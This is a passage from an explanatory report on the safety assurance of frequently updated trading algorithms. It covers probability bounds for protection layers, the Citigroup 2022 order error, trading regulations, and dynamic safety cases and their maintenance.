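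In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier with little risk of a false alarm.

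### Multiplying by the probability of imperfection

The broker cannot multiply the pfds of its algorithm and its protection layer to find how often both fail, because both may fail on the same hard demands, as separately written programs do. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on no others. Each program then has a pfd of 1 in 1,000. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000, which is 100 times the 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their pfds.

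*Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) calculates what an assessor can claim without being sure that the two programs fail independently. If each program has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000, and the assessor is 90% confident that they fail together no more often than independent programs would, the system's expected pfd could be as high as 1 in 10,000. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, this bound falls to about 1 in 48,000.

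Littlewood and Rushby found a simpler result for a second channel that may be perfect, meaning it will never have the critical failure however long it runs. Their work grew out of the assessment of Britain's Sizewell B reactor. The reactor's primary protection system was required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 1,000. It had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was perfect. The secondary system was hard-wired and far simpler, so it was at least plausible to claim that it had no design faults.

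Let p_A be the pfd of the first channel and p_B the probability that the second is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and the second can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect second channel fails every time the first does. Whether the second channel is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so once p_A is known, this fact gives no information about whether the first channel will fail on the next demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

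probability of system failure ≤ p_A × p_B.

If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. The result depends on several conditions:

- Either channel can make the system safe without the other.
- "Perfect" refers to the critical failure in question. A test that reveals such a failure destroys the claim.
- The assessor's doubts about the two channels are independent, apart from an allowance C for causes that could defeat both.

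With the allowance, the bound becomes C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the result to about 1 in 50,000. They consider values of p_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for carefully verified software. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the approach in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* to a "quasi-perfect" second channel, which might fail but only extremely rarely.

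Littlewood and Rushby also derived a version for a monitor that watches a working system, which is closer to the broker's case. The rate of undetected failures is at most the working system's failure rate times the monitor's probability of imperfection, plus an allowance for parts the two share. If the algorithm tries to buy too many shares on 1 order in 1,000, and the monitoring layer has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is about one excess purchase a year.

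That figure is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the layer is perfect and the excess purchases never happen, and a 1% chance that it is imperfect, in which case there could be 104 in a year. The first excess purchase would prove that the layer is imperfect, so the broker should suspend trading as soon as it happens.

The layer makes weekly updates easier because the same 1% doubt covers every version, as long as the layer and its surroundings stay the same. The broker then needs only modest evidence about each Monday's new version. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 failure-free tests give 95% confidence that p_A is below 1 in 1,000, and the broker's five computers could run them in ten minutes.

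Common causes can easily dominate this calculation. If staff enter the wrong limit for one order in 20,000 and the algorithm follows the same wrong number, C is 1 in 20,000 and the bound worsens to about 1 in 17,000. A better algorithm or a better-verified layer would hardly improve the bound.

Needless blocks also cost money. Suppose an excess purchase costs 100,000 and a needless block costs 10,000. The layer cuts the expected cost of excess purchases from 10.4 million a year to 104,000. But if there is a 1% chance that the layer has a fault that blocks one legitimate order in 100, the expected cost of needless blocks is also 104,000 a year, from about 10 blocks. Ordinary trading reveals most faults of this kind quickly, but it may not reveal one that appears only in a crisis, as one did on Flight 903.

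### Proof of a limited property

Proof is one way to reduce p_B, and it is much easier for a short piece of code that does one thing. Nobody can state mathematically what good trading is in every market, but "never buy more than the client ordered" can be written in one line. Littlewood and Rushby also mention tools that automatically generate a monitor from such a statement.

Proofs about real software used to take a great deal of labour. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that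 the proofs ran to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. A proof-checking program can check proofs of this length, which are too long for a person to check by reading.

The proved properties were narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 specified ways of running the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system. Within those bounds, the programs finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check. A trading program could have all these properties and still buy ten times as many shares as intended.

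Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and how to model the surroundings. They work for a firm that sells verification, but the broker's case supports their argument. A proof that assumes the exchange reports every fill correctly gives no protection against a misreported fill.

The Anthropic project is strong evidence that a broker could now afford a first proof of its protection layer. It is weaker evidence that the broker could re-prove a property every week, because a small change to the code can invalidate much of a proof. The broker can mostly avoid this problem by keeping the layer fixed, since a proof that holds for any algorithm still holds when the algorithm changes. Weekly proofs would be more useful for limits that depend on the algorithm's own code, such as the rules that turn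 price predictions into orders. The broker would also have to check each week that the property is still the right one.

### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's London business had many limits in place on 2 May 2022, when a trader who meant to sell shares worth $58 million created orders worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth $7,684.40. The trader then checked the field for the total value, but its price feed was down. The software used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

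| Control | Setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Block on each order | $2 billion or 200 million shares | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Block on the total value of the basket | None on this desk | Nothing to stop the basket |
| Block on order size relative to daily trading | None on this route, 95% on another | Nothing to stop the orders |
| Warnings that the trader could override | Several, including $100 million for the basket | The trader overrode them |
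| Checks on entry to the trading system | Missing data and closed markets | Stopped 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Four controls | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Staff monitoring | Alerts for orders above $25 million | 284 alerts, none escalated |

The warnings appeared in a single list of 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The warning about the whole basket gave no value because price data was missing. The trader clicked "OK" on a final screen that did show the correct remaining total, about $196 billion.

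The 291 remaining orders averaged about $670 million each, well below the $2 billion limit. Only a limit on their total value would have applied to the mistaken basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA concluded that this kind of limit would have stopped the whole basket, as would the 95% limit on order size from the other route.

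One of the automatic controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. The execution algorithm spread its sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice the error and cancel the orders after 14 minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

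The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large British financial firms, found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them (*Final Notice*, 2024). A test that did so might have revealed the gap. Citigroup later added a $4 billion limit on baskets and cut the limit on single orders to $250 million. The basket limit would still allow an order almost 70 times larger than the trader intended, so it protects against disasters but not every serious mistake.

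### The US market access rule

In 2010, the US SEC made limits of this kind compulsory with its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including those that let clients trade through their connection. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's controls must check it against a preset limit on total credit or capital. They must also reject orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates.

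The rule lets the broker choose the numerical limits, so a firm can comply with limits that are too loose to help. It does require the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of its limits, with narrow exceptions. A client that could raise its own limit would have little protection from its own mistakes. The same applies to traders inside a firm. The PRA found that Citigroup's derivatives traders had changed a maximum-value control 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

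A limit also has to be enforced. Knight Capital, the first firm the SEC charged under the rule, had a $2 million limit on the account that collected its unwanted shares, but no automatic control stopped trading when the account exceeded it.

### Do bounded actions prevent extreme effects?

The case for protection layers rests on a simple inequality. If each action does at most h of harm, at most N actions can occur before the layer stops the algorithm, and stopping does at most s of harm, then

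total harm ≤ N × h + s.

Suppose the broker limits each child order to 5,000 shares at a price within 3% of a fixed reference. If the reference price is 10, the client can overpay by at most 1,500 per child order. But if 2,000 parent orders a week produce 50 child orders each, the total could reach 150 million a week without any order breaking the limit. The broker therefore also needs a limit on total losses, and the layer that enforces it must measure them as they build up.

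This measurement is difficult in markets. A reactor has a definite temperature, but Bloomfield and Wetherilt note that experts disagree about whether a market passes through recognisable states before a crash. While Citigroup's orders were pushing prices down, the staff responsible for monitoring them were calling other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. Data may also be missing when it is most needed. The layer can block orders whenever it lacks a price, which is safer than using −1, but it will then block many legitimate orders in a crisis.

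Stopping is safe for a reactor that can then cool itself down, but a half-finished trade may be riskier than a finished one. In May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to transfer a client's holding. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff noticed only that the purchase had been rejected, split it in two, and got one part, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The layer should therefore treat linked orders as one and have a plan for completing or reversing them.

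A market can also become unsafe while every firm stays within its own limits. If fifty firms each limit their sales to 2% of the previous minute's volume, together they can still sell as much as the whole market traded in that minute. In the Flash Crash, firms acting within their usual limits helped spread the fall. Bloomfield and Wetherilt suggested that exchanges should be able to tolerate any single rogue algorithm and have separate protection against dangerous collective behaviour, though nobody had yet designed such protection.

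Finally, a monitor that catches only some dangerous actions may become less useful when the algorithm changes. Suppose the monitor checks only the size of orders, and one version of the algorithm attempts 100 dangerous orders a year, 99 of them too large. The monitor stops those 99 and one gets through. The next version attempts only 10 dangerous orders a year, but they are all for the wrong company's shares, so all 10 get through even though the algorithm itself has become ten times safer. The broker therefore cannot assume that the monitor's 99% success rate will hold for a new version, whereas a proof that the client never receives too many shares remains valid.

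Bloomfield and Wetherilt warn that safety measures sometimes bring only temporary improvements because people adapt to them. If the broker's developers test less because they expect the layer to catch their mistakes, p_A may rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, making the bound on excess purchases ten times worse. The broker can watch for this by counting the orders the layer blocks, because each justified block is a failure of the current version, even though the client never notices it.

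## Safety cases for software that changes often

A broker with a simulator, a staged rollout and a protection layer has evidence from each, but no single source shows that next month will pass without extreme behaviour. A safety case is the document that combines this evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the layer blocks every excess purchase". Evidence, such as a set of test results, establishes facts. The argument explains why the evidence makes the claim believable, usually by splitting a large claim into smaller ones.

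A test report contains only evidence. It may record 30,000 orders without a failure, but not why those orders resemble next month's. A company can complete a compliance checklist without making its own argument for safety. Kelly (2011) explains in *Safety Cases* that under prescriptive rules a company claims safety by satisfying the regulator's requirements, whereas under goal-based rules it has to produce its own adequate argument that it meets a high-level objective. Kelly prefers an argument partly because developers know more about their products than regulators do. Citigroup could have ticked "limits on order size" on a checklist in 2022. To argue that its limits would stop a mistaken basket of shares, it would have had to explain how, and the desk had no limit on baskets.

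### A case for the broker

Suppose the broker wants to claim "no order flow beyond limit L in the next month, with 99% confidence". Order flow means the shares the algorithm buys for a client, and L is the number of shares on the client's order as staff entered it. A month is four weeks, or 8,000 parent orders. The broker's protection layer, described earlier, counts bought and open shares and rejects any order that would take the total past L.

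| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The layer enforces L whatever the algorithm does | Mathematical proof, independent code review, tests with planted faults | 1% |
| 2. Every order passes through the layer | Only the layer has the exchange login; daily comparison with the exchange's records | 0.2% |
| 3. The exchange behaves as the proof assumes | The exchange's rules, tests of the connection | 0.2% |
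| 4. The algorithm tries to exceed L on fewer than 1 in 10,000 orders | 30,000 failure-free simulated orders | 5% |

The argument is that an excess purchase can happen only if sub-claim 2 or 3 is false, or if the layer is faulty and the algorithm tries to exceed L at least once. If sub-claim 4 is true, the chance of at least one attempt in 8,000 orders is at most 1 − 0.9999^8,000, or 55%. If it is false, the broker assumes that an attempt is certain. The overall chance of an attempt is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.55, or 57%, and

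chance of an excess purchase ≤ 0.2% + 0.2% + 1% × 57% = 0.97%.

That is just within the permitted 1%. The calculation assumes that the broker's doubts about the layer and the algorithm are independent. It also treats the 5% as the probability that sub-claim 4 is false, which a clean test alone does not establish. The other three doubts are judgements, and if either of the 0.2% figures were really 0.3%, the case would fail.

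Writing the claim down also shows that it doesn't cover mistakes in order entry. If staff mistype one order in 20,000, there is a 33% chance that at least one of the month's 8,000 orders has the wrong limit. The broker therefore couldn't reach 99% confidence if L meant the number of shares the client wanted. Order entry needs a separate safety case, and a reader concerned about clients has reason to ask for that one too.

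### Two changes to the algorithm

On the second Monday, the broker retrains the model that predicts prices. On the third, the broker lets the algorithm send orders to a second exchange when the first is slow.

| Evidence | After retraining | After adding the second exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Proof and review of the layer | Survives | Survives if the layer's code is unchanged |
| Exclusive login and daily comparison | Survives | Redo for the new exchange |
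| Exchange rules and connection tests | Survives | Redo; sub-claim 3 falls |
| 30,000 simulated orders | Redo | Redo with both exchanges in the simulator |

Retraining costs little. The broker's five computers can repeat the 30,000 tests in an hour and forty minutes, and nothing else needs attention.

The second exchange is a bigger problem. Suppose it sometimes confirms a cancellation and then reports that it had already filled the order. The algorithm has bought 395,000 of the client's 400,000 shares and has an order open for the last 5,000. It cancels that order, the exchange confirms, and the layer subtracts 5,000 from the open shares. The algorithm then sends a new order for 5,000, which the layer correctly allows. The exchange later reports that it filled both orders, so the client owns 405,000 shares. The proof of the layer contains no mistake, but one of its premises is false at this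 exchange, so sub-claim 3 fails and therefore the top claim does too.

The broker could leave the second exchange out of Monday's release, or it could make the layer count cancelled shares as open until the exchange's final report for the day. The second option changes the layer's code, so the broker would have to redo the proof.

The month-long claim is also weak because three of the four versions it covers have not been written when the month begins. Even if every version passes 30,000 tests, there is a separate 5% doubt about each one. The chance of an attempt is then up to 22% a week and 63% over the month, which raises the chance of an excess purchase to 1.03%, so the broker can no longer claim 99% if it updates weekly. Testing each version on 46,000 orders, enough for 99% confidence in sub-claim 4, brings the figure back to 0.97%. But because three versions cannot be tested before the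 month starts, the evidence for sub-claim 4 at that point has to be the broker's commitment to release no version that fails the test, together with reasons to believe the broker will keep it.

### Dynamic safety cases

The broker's safety case fits in a small table. In a larger case, requirements, arguments and evidence depend on one another, so a single change can spread through them. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this a "ripple effect". Standards required companies to revise their safety cases after changes but offered little advice on how. Dividing the case into modules, like using a fixed protection layer, limits how far a change spreads. A change inside one module need not affect the others if its connections to them stay the same. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines modules with checks during operation of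 whether the assumptions made at design time still hold.

Those checks come from the dynamic safety case, which Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). A traditional case establishes enough confidence to approve a system for service. If a company later had to update its argument because of what happened in operation, the argument was traditionally considered invalid to begin with, as Denney, Menzies and Pai summarise in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2023). Revision is a normal part of a dynamic case. Its developers identify where they are uncertain, monitor those points in operation, analyse the data to update their confidence in each claim, and respond by changing the system or the case.

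This cycle should catch practical drift, in which operators gradually use up a system's safety margins to improve its performance. Denney and Pai discuss it in a later paper, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), using the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway with a neural network estimating its position. To free the runway sooner, operators might let the aircraft wander further from the centre line, or wait longer before switching off a doubtful position estimate. If nothing goes wrong, the change looks harmless and they may relax another limit. The risk rises meanwhile, and the first visible sign of it may be an accident.

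A broker could drift in the same way if it raised a price limit by one percentage point every time the limit blocked a profitable order.

### Safety performance indicators and UL 4600

For monitoring, Denney and Pai define an indicator as a metric with a threshold over a stated amount of operation. If the target is at most one runway departure per million taxi operations, the indicator is the number of departures in a million operations, with a threshold of one. They also set indicators for particular conditions. If 10% of operations take place at dusk on a wet runway, the indicator for those conditions allows one departure in 100,000 such operations. That one departure is all the target allows in a million operations overall, so the target is then met only if there are no departures in any other conditions.

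UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, makes safety performance indicators part of the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the standard requires developers to use these indicators to systematically collect possible violations of safety claims. Unlike an ordinary performance statistic, each indicator is attached to a claim, so when it crosses its threshold, the developer knows which part of the argument to doubt.

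An indicator attached to the broker's top claim would be almost useless, since it would read zero every month until the disaster. Indicators on the sub-claims give earlier warning. For sub-claim 4, the broker can count the excess orders that the layer blocks. If 1 in 10,000 of the algorithm's orders would exceed L, the chance of four or more blocks in a month is 0.9%. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 96%. Four blocks in a month are therefore a good reason to withdraw sub-claim 4. For sub-claim 3, a single difference between the layer's count and the exchange's final record is enough to withdraw it.

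But a count of blocks doesn't show how large the risk to the client is until somebody puts it back into the argument. Denney and Pai make this criticism of earlier approaches, which could indicate that part of an argument had become invalid but left the change in risk implicit. They connect each indicator to a model of how accidents happen and which barriers prevent them. In the broker's case, the equivalent is the short formula for an excess purchase. If sub-claim 4 fails completely and an attempt becomes certain, the bound rises from 0.97% to 1.4%. The broker can then no longer justify the top claim at 99%, but can still make it at 98.6%, and may reasonably keep trading while it looks for the fault.

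*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) updates confidence in a different way. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. In its standard conversion from counts, r supporting observations and s contrary ones give

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

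After eight successful checks and no failures, belief is 0.8 and uncertainty 0.2. Adding half the uncertainty to the belief gives 0.9, the same answer as the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula. Recording uncertainty separately distinguishes a claim with no evidence from one with plenty of evidence on both sides. Combining opinions across a whole argument is harder. In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that they can give implausible results. The broker's method of adding doubts is cruder, but its assumptions are easier to see.

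### Assurance 2.0 and the recording of doubts

Indicators can only test claims that somebody thought to monitor. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the 2012 review of trading, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International have since developed Assurance 2.0, an approach that involves more effort to find reasons why a case might be wrong, which they call defeaters. The people writing a case record each defeater in the argument, beside the claim it threatens. They then refute it with further argument and evidence, change the system or the claim, or accept it openly as a residual doubt.

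Their standard for a finished case is that the assessor should be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. A large amount of favourable evidence may not meet this standard, because one unresolved doubt can matter more than another million successful tests.

A broker using this method might have written beside sub-claim 3, "The exchange may report a fill after confirming a cancellation." The first exchange's rules and a test of late cancellations could refute this doubt for that exchange. When the developers proposed a second exchange, they would find the doubt on record and see that the evidence against it applied only to the first. Without the record, they would have to think of the problem again, possibly after the people who first thought of it had left.

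The list of old doubts is probably the most useful part of Assurance 2.0 for software that changes often, because each doubt is something to recheck. The list can't include doubts that nobody raised. The broker has to reopen refuted doubts when the evidence against them expires, or the list will make an old case look more thorough than it is.

### Why continuous updating is hard to scale

Researchers have studied dynamic safety cases for over a decade, but Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* that practical applications remain scarce. They are trying the idea on cobots, robots that work alongside people, partly because existing frameworks give too little guidance for any particular field.

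Lee and colleagues try to reduce the work with reusable templates for AI systems. Their templates specify types of claim, argument and evidence, and they add patterns for recurring problems, including one for systems that change after release. They also propose three tools: a builder that adds new test results to the case, a validator that checks that the case is complete and its evidence authentic, and a registry that keeps the approved versions for regulators and auditors. They illustrate the approach with a government system that evaluates tenders.

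Templates save the most effort when the same questions apply to each new version. Lee and colleagues give several reasons why this may not hold for AI systems. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so a new version may need claims that the old case did not contain. There may be no correct answer to compare with, so developers argue instead that the new system is no worse than the existing one, and they have to redo the comparison when either system changes. A company that builds on another company's model may not control when that model is updated, or even know about the update. If the broker rented its price model from such a supplier, an update on a Wednesday could make the broker's tests out of date, with no Monday release to prompt anyone to repeat them.

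The work of keeping a safety case current is easy to underestimate. Suppose a full case has 200 pieces of evidence, each weekly update affects 10% of them, and a specialist needs two hours to assess each affected piece. That is 40 hours a week, or one full-time specialist for one algorithm. A firm with 100 such algorithms would need 100 specialists. Software can rerun the tests and mark which results have expired, but it is much harder to automate judgements such as whether a late-reported fill undermines the proof of a protection layer. The practical way to reduce the work is to design the system so that most updates affect few claims, as retraining did in the broker's case.

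Updating less often takes less work but can delay the response to signs of danger. Popov points out that reviews in safety-critical industries are typically a year or more apart, and argues that waiting that long to respond is itself a risk for autonomous vehicles.

### Rules for changing trading algorithms

The main European rules on algorithmic trading are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must have a clear method for developing and testing it. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release, but the rules do not require a regulator to approve each version. The method must ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must test for this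 away from its live systems. It must also record when each material change was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

For controlled deployment, the same regulation requires a firm to set limits beforehand on the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the positions the strategy may hold and the number of venues it uses. With a limit on venues, somebody at the broker would have had to approve the second exchange. The firm must also test its connection to a new venue, including whether the algorithm works with the venue's matching system as intended. A test of ordinary orders could easily miss a late fill, however.

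*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires the firm to assess itself once a year. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. For changes during the year, the depth of review must be proportionate to the size of the change. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on extreme behaviour, though the rule is sensible for most purposes. Adding an exchange might take ten lines of code, while retraining alters thousands of weights yet leaves most of the broker's safety case intact.

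None of these provisions sets a tolerable probability of extreme behaviour or a required level of confidence, so a firm could comply by running either 300 simulated orders or 300,000.

The FCA found in its 2025 review that British firms' self-assessments had improved since 2018, but some left out parts of the rules, such as those on outsourced computing. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge them effectively. The FCA gave each firm feedback and used attestations with two of the ten firms to make sure they made progress (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

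ESMA reached a similar conclusion about limits on orders in its 2026 briefing. Most firms had them, but their use and governance varied and were not always robust. ESMA wants each annual self-assessment to go through the rules article by article and give clear reasons for the firm's view of its compliance. This makes the self-assessments easier to compare, but they are closer to reasoned checklists than to safety cases, because no single claim about the algorithm depends on all the answers. ESMA's list of changes that may call for retesting is more useful for the broker's purpose. It includes changes to risk limits, kill switches, data feeds and outside suppliers as well as to the algorithm, so it covers the evidence behind all four sub-claims.

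### Changes approved in advance

American medical regulation goes further in approving changes before anyone makes them. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. Guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 for devices using AI recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
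- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the criteria each must meet;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, a manufacturer that follows the protocol can make those changes without a new application. Other significant changes still need FDA review. The law also contains a safeguard against bio-creep. A later device that relies on a comparison with this one must be compared with the version the FDA authorised, not with a version changed under the plan.

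The EU AI Act of 2024 uses a similar idea for high-risk AI systems, although those provisions have yet to take effect. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn after its release, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documentation for the original assessment. The Act gives much less detail than the FDA's guidance about what such a description should contain. These provisions would not help the broker, because ESMA notes that AI for algorithmic trading is not currently on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though that list is reviewed every year.

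The broker could still write a plan of this kind for itself. The plan might permit weekly retraining on the previous year's data, require 46,000 failure-free tests of every version, and exclude any change to the protection layer or the list of exchanges. The second Monday's update would fall within this plan, but the third Monday's would need a new decision.

### Should regulators approve the process instead of each version?

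The practical argument for approving a process instead of each version is that reviewers have limited time. If a regulator can spend 100 hours a year on the broker's algorithm, it can spend about two hours on each of 52 versions or all 100 on the process that produces them. Two hours is not enough to find a subtle fault. A slow review of each version would also delay repairs, so a dangerous version might stay in use while its replacement waited for approval.

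For the approval to cover versions that do not yet exist, however, several things must be true:

1. The plan defines which changes are permitted.
2. The required tests would reject a dangerous version anywhere in the permitted range, with the stated confidence.
3. The developers follow the plan every time.
4. Operating conditions stay within those the plan assumed, or monitoring detects the difference in time.
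5. Therefore each version released under the plan is acceptably safe.

Approved ranges can allow an extreme combination of settings that nobody tested. Suppose the plan lets the broker set the size of child orders anywhere from 100 to 5,000 shares and the gap between them anywhere from 1 to 60 seconds. The usual setting is 500 shares every 30 seconds, or 1,000 a minute. Testers try the largest size with the usual gap, which gives 10,000 shares a minute, and the shortest gap with the usual size, which gives 30,000. Both work. A later version uses the largest size and the shortest gap together, each within its approved range, and buys 300,000 shares a minute. It completes the pension fund's whole order in 80 seconds and drives the price up sharply without ever exceeding L.

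When there are two settings, the broker could test all the corners or limit the number of shares per minute. A retrained model has thousands of weights and no obvious corners, so nobody can fully explore the range of a plan that permits "retraining". Testing every version before release reduces this problem, because each test has to cover only one existing version. Even so, premise 2 is most believable when something fixed, such as the protection layer, limits what every version in the range can do.

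Premise 3 depends on people who have deadlines. They will be tempted to skip three hours of required testing when a fix is urgent, so the plan needs records that somebody outside the development team checks. Premise 4 fails in the way the second exchange showed, except that the exchange could change its behaviour without any action by the broker. A plan should therefore include conditions for suspending it. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the broker should lose its permission to release new versions under the plan until it has repaired the case.

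If those conditions are met, approving the process seems better than approving each version when changes are small and frequent and a fixed limit stays in place. Process approval is a poor substitute for a separate review when a change adds a new action, a new market or a new way to bypass the limit.

### Confirmation bias and the evidence on safety cases

The person who writes a safety case usually works for the company that wants to release the system, and is naturally inclined to look for evidence that it is safe rather than evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's manufacturer had completed a safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, called the case "a lamentable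 job from start to finish". It had missed the dangers that mattered, and he blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, which reduced the work to documenting what everyone already believed.

Weekly releases could make this worse. After fifty successful releases, a reviewer has good reason to expect the next to be fine, and a pre-filled template makes it easy to agree. Recording defeaters gives the reviewer specific objections to answer. The broker could also pay an independent team to find a flaw in the case, or occasionally plant a false premise in a draft, as it plants faults in the algorithm, and see whether the reviewers notice. The more planted errors they miss, the less their approval should count as evidence that a case is sound.

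There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) observe that proponents have justified them with theories of argument and with plausible, common-sense reasoning. Habli is himself a supporter of the approach who helped to invent the dynamic safety case. British industry has long used safety cases, but their effect is hard to isolate because they are usually introduced alongside other reforms. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but they were only part of a public inquiry's 106 recommendations, so any later improvement could have several causes.

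An aircraft without a safety case might have had the same fault as the Nimrod, so the Nimrod does not show that safety cases fail in general. A fairer test would be to give several teams the same algorithm with known faults, have some write a safety case and others an ordinary test report, and count the dangerous versions each group approved. A trading firm that releases a version every week could run a small trial like this on its old releases, since it already knows some of their faults.
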